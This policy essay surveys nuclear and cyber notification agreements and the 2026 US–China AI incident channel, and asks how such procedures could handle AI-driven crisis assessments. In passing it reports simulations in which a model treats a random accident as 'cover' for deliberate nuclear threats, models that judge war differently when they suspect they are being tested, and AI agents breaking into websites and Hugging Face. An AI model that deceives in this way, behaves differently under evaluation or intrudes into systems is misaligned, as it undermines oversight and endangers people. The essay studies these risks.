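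Under an agreement signed on 21 February 2007, India and Pakistan must immediately tell each other about any accident involving their nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout to the other country or create a risk of nuclear war between them. They can use the hotline between their foreign secretaries or the one between their armies' directors of military operations. The agreement ran for five years at a time. The two governments extended it in 2012 and again in 2017, to February 2022, but it is unclear whether they have renewed it since.

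### The BrahMos of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Pakistani military said its air defense center picked up the missile over India at 6:43 p.m. The missile turned toward Pakistan, flew 124 kilometers into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

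India did not explain the firing for two days. The Pakistani military announced the crash on the evening of 10 March. On 11 March the Indian Defense Ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing, which it called deeply regrettable. Pakistan demanded to know why India had not informed it at once and asked for a joint investigation, which India did not grant. Five months later India's air force dismissed three officers after an inquiry found that they had not followed standard procedures.

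Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. According to the same report, India did not use the hotline between the two armies and was busy shutting down its other missiles to prevent a second accident. If this is right, Pakistan held back because people doubted what they were seeing, as Petrov did in 1983, and the agreements played no part.

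India probably did not break either agreement. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. Pakistan had wanted it to cover cruise missiles too, but India refused. The 2007 agreement, if it was still in force, covers accidents relating to nuclear weapons, and India treats the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. But the Pakistani officers could not tell from radar what the missile was carrying. They faced the kind of danger that both agreements were meant to reduce, and neither gave them a right to an explanation.

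A broader duty could have helped after the flight, when Pakistani commanders spent two days deciding how to respond without an Indian explanation, although the hotline was available throughout. It would not have helped during the flight, because seven minutes was hardly enough for the Indian unit to report its mistake to New Delhi, let alone for New Delhi to call Islamabad.

### Launch notices with China

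Russia and China signed an agreement on 13 October 2009 to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. According to published accounts, it covers only missiles with a range over 2,000 kilometers, and only launches in the general direction of the other country. The two governments extended it for ten years in December 2020. Little else is public about how it works, but the extension suggests that both found it useful.

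Russia and China were hardly rivals by then. In October 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, which few governments would do for a likely enemy. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept the same duty toward a country it fears. The new warning system also gives Russia a stronger reason to send notices, because China can now detect a Russian launch itself and mistake it for an attack.

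On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific, its first known test over that ocean since 1980. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, called this a good thing and asked for a regular arrangement. China told several other governments too, but Japan said it had received only a maritime warning about falling space debris. No agreement required China to give notice, so it could choose whom to tell, when and how much.

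This notice at least shows that China can announce a launch despite its secrecy about its missiles. Like Russia's warning about the Oreshnik two months later, it also protected the country that sent it. But a single notice does not help an American radar crew interpret the next launch if it comes without warning, because China may simply have chosen not to announce a test. In August 2026, 41 countries appealed for wider use of launch notices, probably aiming largely at China.

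### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct, opened for signature on 25 November 2002, is an attempt to extend launch notices worldwide. Its members promise to announce their launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles and to publish a yearly outline of their missile policies. A notice should give the missile's general class, launch window, launch area and planned direction. Austria runs the office that passes on the notices.

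About 145 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, up from 93 at the start, but most have no long-range missiles and so no missile launches to announce. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea have stayed out. India joined in 2016 and so has promised launch notices to all the other members, while Pakistan gets notices from India only under their 2005 agreement.

The code is not legally binding and sets no deadline for notices and no minimum range. Members can therefore disagree about what they have to announce, and nobody can rule on the disagreement. The code also leaves out cruise missiles. It is probably most valuable for covering pairs of countries that would never negotiate their own agreement. The bilateral notices are more useful to a warning crew in Moscow or Washington because they have a fixed deadline and format.

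### Cyber incidents and the message of October 2016

On 17 June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three arrangements for handling cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software. Officials could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers at any hour to ask about incidents that concerned national security. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The two governments also created a working group on cyber threats, but the United States suspended it in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea.

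The message line outlasted the working group. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, Washington used it to complain about hacking that targeted state election systems from servers in Russia. Accounts differ on the channel used. News reports described a "red phone", and the Russia Matters list names the presidential hotline. But within weeks American officials told the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius that the message had gone through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, in the channel's first use for a cyber incident. Their account is more convincing because the 2013 arrangement had assigned this kind of message to the centers.

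The Washington Post later reported that Russia confirmed receipt of the message the next day, replied only after the election, and denied the accusation. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in 2019 that Russia wanted to publish the correspondence, which ran from October 2016 to January 2017, but that Washington had refused. On 29 December 2016, Obama expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

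American officials saw no serious attack on the voting itself. The message is hard to credit for this, because Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and Russia may never have planned such an attack. WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

The centers worked in 2016, since the message arrived and Moscow acknowledged it within a day. But Washington was accusing Moscow and asking it about its own suspected secret operation, so an honest answer was unlikely. When Richard Armitage explained the American alert in September 2001, Moscow wanted the information and he wanted Moscow to believe it. A channel of this kind would be more useful if one government feared the other might blame it for a third party's attack.

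In September 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower agreement to hold regular talks about cybercrime and set up a hotline for stalled requests. There is little public evidence that anyone relied on the hotline. Even when a line exists, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

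### What the successful copies had in common

| Agreement | What calls for a notice | Can the other side detect it anyway? | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union with France (1976) and Britain (1977) | A nuclear accident | Rarely | No known notice |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | A ballistic missile test | Partly | Notices continued through crises |
| India–Pakistan, 2007 | A nuclear weapon accident | Rarely | Did not clearly apply to the BrahMos |
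| Russia–China, 2009 | A long-range launch toward the other | Usually | Extended in 2020 |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | Depends on the country | Uneven, and major missile powers are absent |
| US–Russia cyber arrangement, 2013 | A question about a serious cyber incident | Often, but not who did it | One exchange known, answered late |

Launch notices between pairs of states have worked best, for much the same reasons as the US–Soviet agreement of 1988. The sender plans the launch, so it has days to write the message and does not need an urgent decision from a minister. It must report every launch of the agreed type, whether or not the launch looks dangerous. Governments could also use existing offices, such as foreign ministries and embassies.

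An accident notice is much harder to send. An officer has to admit a mistake while it is still unfolding, superiors have to approve the admission, and a rival may use it against them. India's two days of silence fit this explanation well.

The comparison is a little unfair to the accident agreements. Countries test missiles every year, so a launch agreement soon builds up a record, while serious nuclear accidents are rare and governments may hide the notices about them. Governments may have fulfilled one of these duties in secret. But India gave no prompt explanation after the BrahMos launch, which was close to an ideal occasion for one.

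### A promise about nuclear decisions

The first US–Chinese understanding on AI and nuclear weapons was a statement of principle. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully. The statement did not create an office, a message format or a way to verify compliance.

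The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and assessments on which a leader bases that decision. A president who gave the order personally would satisfy it even if an AI system had produced the warning he received. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had committed more broadly to keeping humans in control of actions critical to "informing" such a decision as well as carrying it out.

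American and Chinese officials had also begun to talk about AI more generally, at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and that Washington treated the talks mainly as a way to manage security risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilize relations. President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of such talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026.

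### The AI incident channel of September 2026

US–China trade talks then led to a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, set it up during consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

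Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House published the result in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
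| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

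Both versions are looser than the mechanism Bessent had described. Neither requires a government to notify the other of anything, and neither includes the condition about national security. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel starts without a rule about when to use it.

The United States and China did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident could be a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. These events would require very different messages and different experts to read them.

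According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had also not said by mid-November who would staff each end of the channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the 1987 agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers specified the first types of notice, the equipment and a yearly meeting. Because the AI dialogue falls under the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs or computer chips could interrupt it, much as the Kosovo conflict interrupted work on the Colorado center.

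The published wording also does not mention companies. A government knows before it launches a missile, but an AI company will often learn of an incident before its government does. The Straits Times gives an example in which AI agents built by the American company OpenAI hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the newspaper, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Washington would first have to hear about it from the company, and the two governments have not said whether companies must report such incidents, to whom, or how fast.

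Outside experts disagreed more about what the channel needs than about its value. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize a response. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, emphasized forming a habit of talking before an emergency, which is close to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's argument for routine traffic.

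Beijing had previously preferred a broad, multilateral approach to AI. When a reporter asked whether the narrow channel followed American thinking, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should remain the main forum but China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

### What the November round settled

On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He did not announce that the channel had opened.

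Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

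But no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is therefore safer to treat the military pledge as Bessent's description of a conversation than as a commitment China has accepted in those terms.

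Even on Bessent's account, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves each strike or only the campaign as a whole.

No public account of the Shenzhen meeting defines an AI incident or names the offices that would handle one. The dialogue was to settle both, and the two sides had scheduled its next session for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The outcome of that session is unknown, so the two sides may since have agreed on definitions in private.

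### Is there a US–Russian counterpart?

No US–Russian channel for AI incidents is publicly known. The nearest thing is a declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterward that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

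Washington and Moscow may need a new channel less than Washington and Beijing do. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Russian government network, the intrusion would presumably count as a cyber incident under the 2013 arrangement, regardless of who or what carried it out. The State Department could then send an explanation through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, if the company had told it what happened.

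## Which elements would work for AI-driven crisis assessments?

A government's own analysis can mislead it as badly as a faulty radar. An AI-driven crisis assessment is a judgment of an adversary's actions or intentions that an AI system has produced or largely shaped, and that officials give to decision-makers in a crisis. For example, a language model might read satellite reports, intercepted messages and local news, and conclude that a rival will probably attack within three days. Armed forces want such tools because, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains, models can process more material than people can, and do it faster.

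No false alarm of this kind is publicly known. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA in November 2026 that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start a war. The evidence so far comes mostly from simulations.

### How a model could mislead a government

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

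The five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could therefore get alarming advice by chance. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but not an error that the model makes every time. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

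The test has important limits. Its options did not include asking for more information or contacting the rival privately, which a careful government might well do first. No human experts answered the same questions, so it is unclear whether officers would have been more consistent. The models also recommended actions rather than judging another country's intentions.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) comes closer to a real assessment. It tested several models on the American military build-up near Iran on 27 February 2026, shortly before the war began. Most answered that the situation had gone beyond pressure and was moving toward open conflict, while others described the build-up mainly as leverage for a deal. The majority was right, but the models disagreed about Washington's intentions even though the build-up was plain to see. If Washington had wanted only a deal, most of them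 would have given a false alarm.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public statement of intent and an actual move, which did not have to match. Occasionally the program replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

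Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the rival could not tell them from deliberate moves. One model reasoned that its accident might provide "cover" for deliberate nuclear threats, because the other side did not know what had happened. The 1971 agreement was meant to have each side notify the other of nuclear accidents instead. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's predictions of its rivals' moves were on average 43 points too mild, and Gemini's were 55 points too aggressive.

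GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The sample was also small, at 21 games. And the models played leaders with something to win, which is a different task from summarizing intelligence for a colonel.

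A bad assessment does harm only if people believe it. Uncertainty can easily disappear when someone condenses an intelligence summary into a short brief. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning by language models, penalizes a brief that turns a moderate-confidence judgment about an Iranian proxy into a confirmed fact. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample from the US Military Academy was less prone than the general public to over-rely on AI. That is encouraging, but the experiment could not reproduce the pressure of a real crisis, and Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

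### Why an assessment is harder to report than a launch

Both governments can observe a missile launch, but an AI-driven assessment is secret and exists only in one government's computers and briefing papers. The officials who read it may disagree about it. Even afterward, it may be impossible to tell whether the assessment was wrong. If a model estimates a 30 percent chance of attack and no attack comes, the estimate may still have been reasonable, whereas a report of a launch is false if nobody fired a missile.

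If a notification agreement required governments to report their assessments, one could break the rule for years without its rival noticing. The procedures should therefore cover the visible events that an assessment describes, such as bombers moving to another airfield, or visible actions that follow from it, such as an alert.

Nobody is known to have tried the older procedures on AI-driven assessments. The judgments below are the author's, based on how each procedure worked for missiles and accidents.

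### Notices and questions about visible events

Advance notice of exercises is the most promising element. A large exercise, like a missile test, is planned and visible to the other side, and the sender benefits if nobody mistakes it for an attack. A notice would also give the other side's AI model an innocent explanation for bomber movements before they began.

Advance notice of a launch or exercise can help an AI system only if it reaches the system. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch apparently reached Moscow but not the radar crews, and an AI system could just as easily miss a notice that nobody entered. The existing rules also leave large gaps. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement requires notice of only one strategic exercise a year, and the United States and China have no binding duty to give each other such notice.

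Advance notice of tests on AI systems would be less useful. Developers test models constantly, and the dangerous tests may be those nobody expects to affect the outside world. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, so a notice sent the day before would have described a harmless test.

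The right to ask for clarification, which the 1976 codes created, would also suit AI-driven crisis assessments. A government can ask what the other side's bombers are doing without revealing its own assessment. There is no public evidence that either side ever used the codes, so they show only that two rivals could agree on them. A question that accuses the other side of a secret operation, like the American message of 2016 about election hacking, is unlikely to get an honest answer. The other side has less reason to lie when asked whether a visible movement is an exercise, unless it is preparing an attack.

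Agreed message formats work if they are limited to facts about events. A date, a place and a type of aircraft mean much the same in Washington, Moscow and Beijing, but the words used in assessments do not. For example, "moderate confidence" may mean different things to American and Chinese analysts. Even the launch report for the planned Moscow center had no field for confidence.

### Reporting one's own errors

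The duty to report malfunctions did little to address nuclear accidents, mainly because the government responsible decided whether an accident had to be reported. It would probably do even less for AI-driven crisis assessments. Investigators traced the American false alarm of June 1980 to a faulty chip, but a model that wrongly assesses a military exercise may have no faulty part, and its operators may never learn that the assessment was wrong.

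*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes notification rules for military AI, describes another way to evade such a duty. If the duty begins only when a government formally concludes that something has happened, officials can avoid it by never reaching that conclusion. The paper proposes requiring notice when officials authorize an operation, a step they cannot avoid as easily.

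*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies quickly report serious incidents to the American government. It compares this to the requirement that nuclear power plants notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on the incident's severity. The comparison works within one country, where a regulator can inspect a plant and punish its owner, but Washington and Moscow have no such power over each other.

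A narrower duty could work between governments. Each would have to explain any visible change in its forces' alert level that it had made because of an assessment it later withdrew. Under this rule, Washington would have had to tell Moscow promptly that the American takeoffs in November 1979 followed a mistaken warning and that the aircraft were returning, but it would not have had to describe the fault in its computers.

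The 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems could extend to false or corrupted inputs, such as a forged mobilization order or a doctored satellite image. The duty would be most useful when officials suspect that a third party is trying to start a war between the two countries, because both governments gain from exposing the forgery. The government that supposedly issued a forged order is also well placed to recognize it as a fake, though it is not a neutral judge. If the rival planted the forgery itself, however, reporting it would reveal that the trick had been discovered, and perhaps how.

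### Channels, staff and shared rooms

A permanent technical channel would help if the people who hold the assessments are willing to use it. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already serves 13 treaties and agreements, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, so it could easily handle another kind of message with Russia. The United States and China have less to build on. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the line between the two countries' defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. They also report that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001.

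Choosing an office to run such a channel would also be hard. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and departments with some role in overseeing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for holding risk-reduction talks with another country. China has a similar problem. An intelligence agency would probably hold the assessment and might hesitate to let diplomats ask about it.

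Hiding the source works for reports of events but not for the conclusions that a government draws from them. Launch reports at the planned Moscow center could hide their source because they gave a time and place that the other side could check against its own data. An assessment without its sources gives the other side only an opinion. A Russian officer who read that Washington thought an attack likely could do little with the claim without knowing whether it came from a spy, an analyst or a model.

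Phased exchange has a mixed record. The Moscow center never reached its first phase, whereas the risk reduction centers added new kinds of notice over time. For AI-driven assessments, the two sides could begin with exercise notices, then add questions, and later review past misunderstandings together. Making each step useful in itself would be better than committing in advance to a long program.

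Putting officers side by side worked in Colorado because the Americans could show the Russians processed data about launches without revealing much else. Officers could not compare AI-driven assessments as freely, because those draw on spies, intercepted messages and judgments about the other side's leaders. The comparison would also be a poor check if the two sides' models had been trained on similar material, since both might make the same mistake.

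One government might instead invite the other's officers to test its model. But *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that when the prompt suggested that someone was evaluating the models, domestic support and the chance of success had less influence on how they judged the case for starting a war. A reassuring demonstration might therefore not show how the model would behave in use.

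A temporary center would have to open before a period of known risk. A government might be most likely to get false alarms just after it starts using a new model, much as the Soviet Union did with its new satellites in 1983. But intelligence agencies are unlikely to announce when they will change models, whereas everyone knew when the year 2000 would begin. A large announced exercise would be a better occasion, and liaison officers could spend its two weeks in the other capital answering questions about it. Their government might still recall them if a political crisis broke out.

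| Element | What it relied on before | Does this hold for assessments? | Usefulness (author's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report a malfunction | The side at fault recognizing and admitting an error | Rarely, since the error may never become clear | Low, unless tied to a visible alert |
| Duty to report interference | Signs of jamming or tampering | Only if a third party is the likely culprit | Moderate |
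| Advance notice of exercises and tests | A planned event that the other side can see | Yes for exercises, rarely for tests of AI | High for exercises |
| Right to ask for clarification | Agreed codes and a duty to reply | Yes, if the question is about a visible event | High |
| Agreed message formats | Simple facts with a shared meaning | Yes for events, no for levels of confidence | High for events |
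| Permanent technical channel | Trained staff and routine traffic | Between Washington and Moscow, but not yet Washington and Beijing | High |
| Reports that hide their source | A launch that both sides can check | No | Low |
| Phased exchange | Small additions to a working system | Yes, if each step is useful in itself | Moderate |
| Officers side by side | Processed data that both sides could look at | No for assessments, partly for exercises | Low |
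| Temporary center | A known date and a short period | Only around an announced exercise | Moderate |

### An exercise that looks like an attack

An invented case shows how the more useful elements could work together. In October 2027, Russia begins its second large strategic exercise of the year. Russia announced the first one, so the 1989 agreement does not require it to announce this one. Over two days, 12 heavy bombers move to an Arctic airfield, several submarines go to sea, and the armed forces cancel leave.

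An American model combines these reports and estimates a 40 percent chance of an attack within three days. Officers run the same question four more times and get answers between 5 and 60 percent. They can tell from the spread that the model is unreliable here, but they still don't know what Russia is doing. Some Soviet officials may have similarly feared an attack in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83.

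The American center could send this message to its Russian counterpart:

> **Query 27-014, 12 October 2027, 14:00 GMT**
> **Activity:** Twelve heavy bombers have moved to an Arctic airfield since 10 October.
> **Question:** Is this part of an exercise? If so, when will it end?
> **Launches:** Our warning systems have reported no missile launch.
> **Our forces:** We have not raised our alert level.
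> **Reply:** Please answer by 16:00 GMT if possible.

| Field | What it reveals | Can Moscow verify it? | How easily could Washington fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and time | When Washington asked | Yes, from the time of arrival | With difficulty, but there is little to gain |
| Activity | That Washington is watching the airfield | Yes, from its own records | With difficulty, since Moscow knows where its bombers are |
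| Question | That Washington is unsure what the movement means | No | Easily, if it only wants to learn about the exercise |
| Launches | That warning sensors did not cause the concern | Partly, since Moscow knows whether it has fired but cannot see American screens | Easily |
| Our forces | The state of American forces | Partly, since bombers are visible but submarines at sea are not | Easily for submarines, less so for bombers |
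| Reply | How soon Washington wants an answer | No | Easily, and a short deadline could look like a threat |

The message deliberately omits the model's involvement and the 40 percent figure. Moscow does not need these facts to answer the question and cannot verify them, but it could learn from them which movements alarm the American system. It could then repeat those movements to cause false alarms, or avoid them when preparing a real attack. This omission is the author's own recommendation. The opposite view is also reasonable, since admitting that a machine had raised the alarm might make the question seem less hostile.

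Washington could send this message without a new agreement, because the 1987 rules allow goodwill messages, but they do not require Moscow to answer. The 1976 codes do require a reply, but they cover nuclear incidents and warning signals, and an exercise is probably neither. The most useful new rule would therefore be a short one requiring each side to answer a question about large military movements within a few hours.

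Moscow's reply is more useful if it is hard to fake, as in the calculation about shared warning data. A bare "yes, it is an exercise" would not help much, because an attacker would say the same. Moscow could say, for example, that four of the bombers will fly back to their home base by 20:00 GMT, which Washington can check. An attacker could send four bombers home as a trick, but it would be unable to use them for a while.

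American officers should also read the reply themselves before they enter it into the model. In Payne's games, one model wrote that a rival's mismatched signals meant either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and that it should assume deception. A model that reasons this way could treat an honest explanation as further evidence of an attack.

### What others have proposed

The earliest widely cited proposal concerned autonomous machines in the field rather than AI analysis. *AI and international stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) suggested confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of war through openness rather than by limiting weapons. One was an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would help if, for example, a drone ship rammed another country's vessel and nobody knew whether its owner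 had intended the collision. The paper called confidence-building measures "not a panacea". *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued for a direct line two years before the US and China agreed to set up a channel.

Elmgren and Koh proposed the most detailed version after the Beijing summit of May 2026. Their channel would be voluntary and narrow, and civilian agencies would run it. On the American side, they suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" in the State Department, with a deputy director from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. Staff would send regular non-emergency messages to stay practiced in using the channel.

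However, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and that requires an urgent, large-scale response. A model's misreading of an exercise would probably not qualify until someone acted on the model's advice. They also exclude intelligence exchange, so officials could not use the channel to discuss the assessment. These limits make the channel easier to agree on, but leave it mostly unable to deal with AI-driven crisis assessments.

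*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS report, by Godek and Elmgren in September 2026, proposed a standing dialogue to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterward. Its model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The reviews could be valuable for assessments. Months after the invented exercise, officers could discuss which movements had caused alarm, with much less at stake than during it. Existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world, which again leaves out AI used for analysis.

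*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) proposed that the US and Chinese militaries discuss how to tell accidents from intended uses of AI-enabled weapons. One of its examples is an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. The paper also called for working-level talks on what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice.

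*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* comes closest to addressing AI-driven assessments by raising the possibility of agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems. Such an agreement would cover warnings, which the Lima statement left out. But neither side could check whether the other's officers had questioned a warning or just approved what the screen showed.

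Other writers propose smaller first steps. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to anything like an arms control deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) accepts that it may be too early for AI arms control and, for that reason, argues for starting with confidence-building measures. An exercise notice would fit either approach because it requires no agreement about AI.

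### Secrets, tricks, false comfort and time

Governments may refuse to take part because they fear giving away secrets. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

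Asking only about visible movements would reduce this problem, since each side usually assumes that the other can see them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* suggests a similar limit for reports on military AI, which would confirm that a review took place and give its conclusion but not the evidence. The White House text of the June 2000 memorandum barred each side from using the information for any other purpose. That rule would be hard to enforce, because an intelligence officer cannot forget what a query revealed. Some disclosure is unavoidable, so a government that considers even its interest in an airfield secret will not send the query.

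A more serious objection is that an attacker can announce an exercise as cover. Russia described its troop movements near Ukraine as exercises before it invaded in February 2022, but the United States did not rely on that explanation and publicly warned of an invasion. A detailed notice also gives analysts something to compare with events. If an exercise is due to end on 15 October and the bombers are still armed and waiting on the 17th, the notice makes the danger easier to see. This works only if analysts and the model check the notice instead of assuming it is true.

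The procedures could also make leaders complacent. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through on threats shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. Years of honest exercise notices could create similar trust, which a surprise attacker could exploit. A government can limit this risk by never letting a reply automatically lower its alert level. Officials might also rely more on a doubtful model if they have a working channel and expect the other side to correct the model's mistakes. No experiment has measured this effect, and it could outweigh the channel's benefit if the model often failed to detect real preparations for war.

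Time is a smaller problem for many assessments than it was for missile warnings. Preparations for an attack usually take days or weeks, so a government can wait two hours for an answer about bombers. If a model is assessing a possible missile launch, officers have only minutes, and a query would probably take too long. They would have to rely on their own sensors and any notice they received before the launch.
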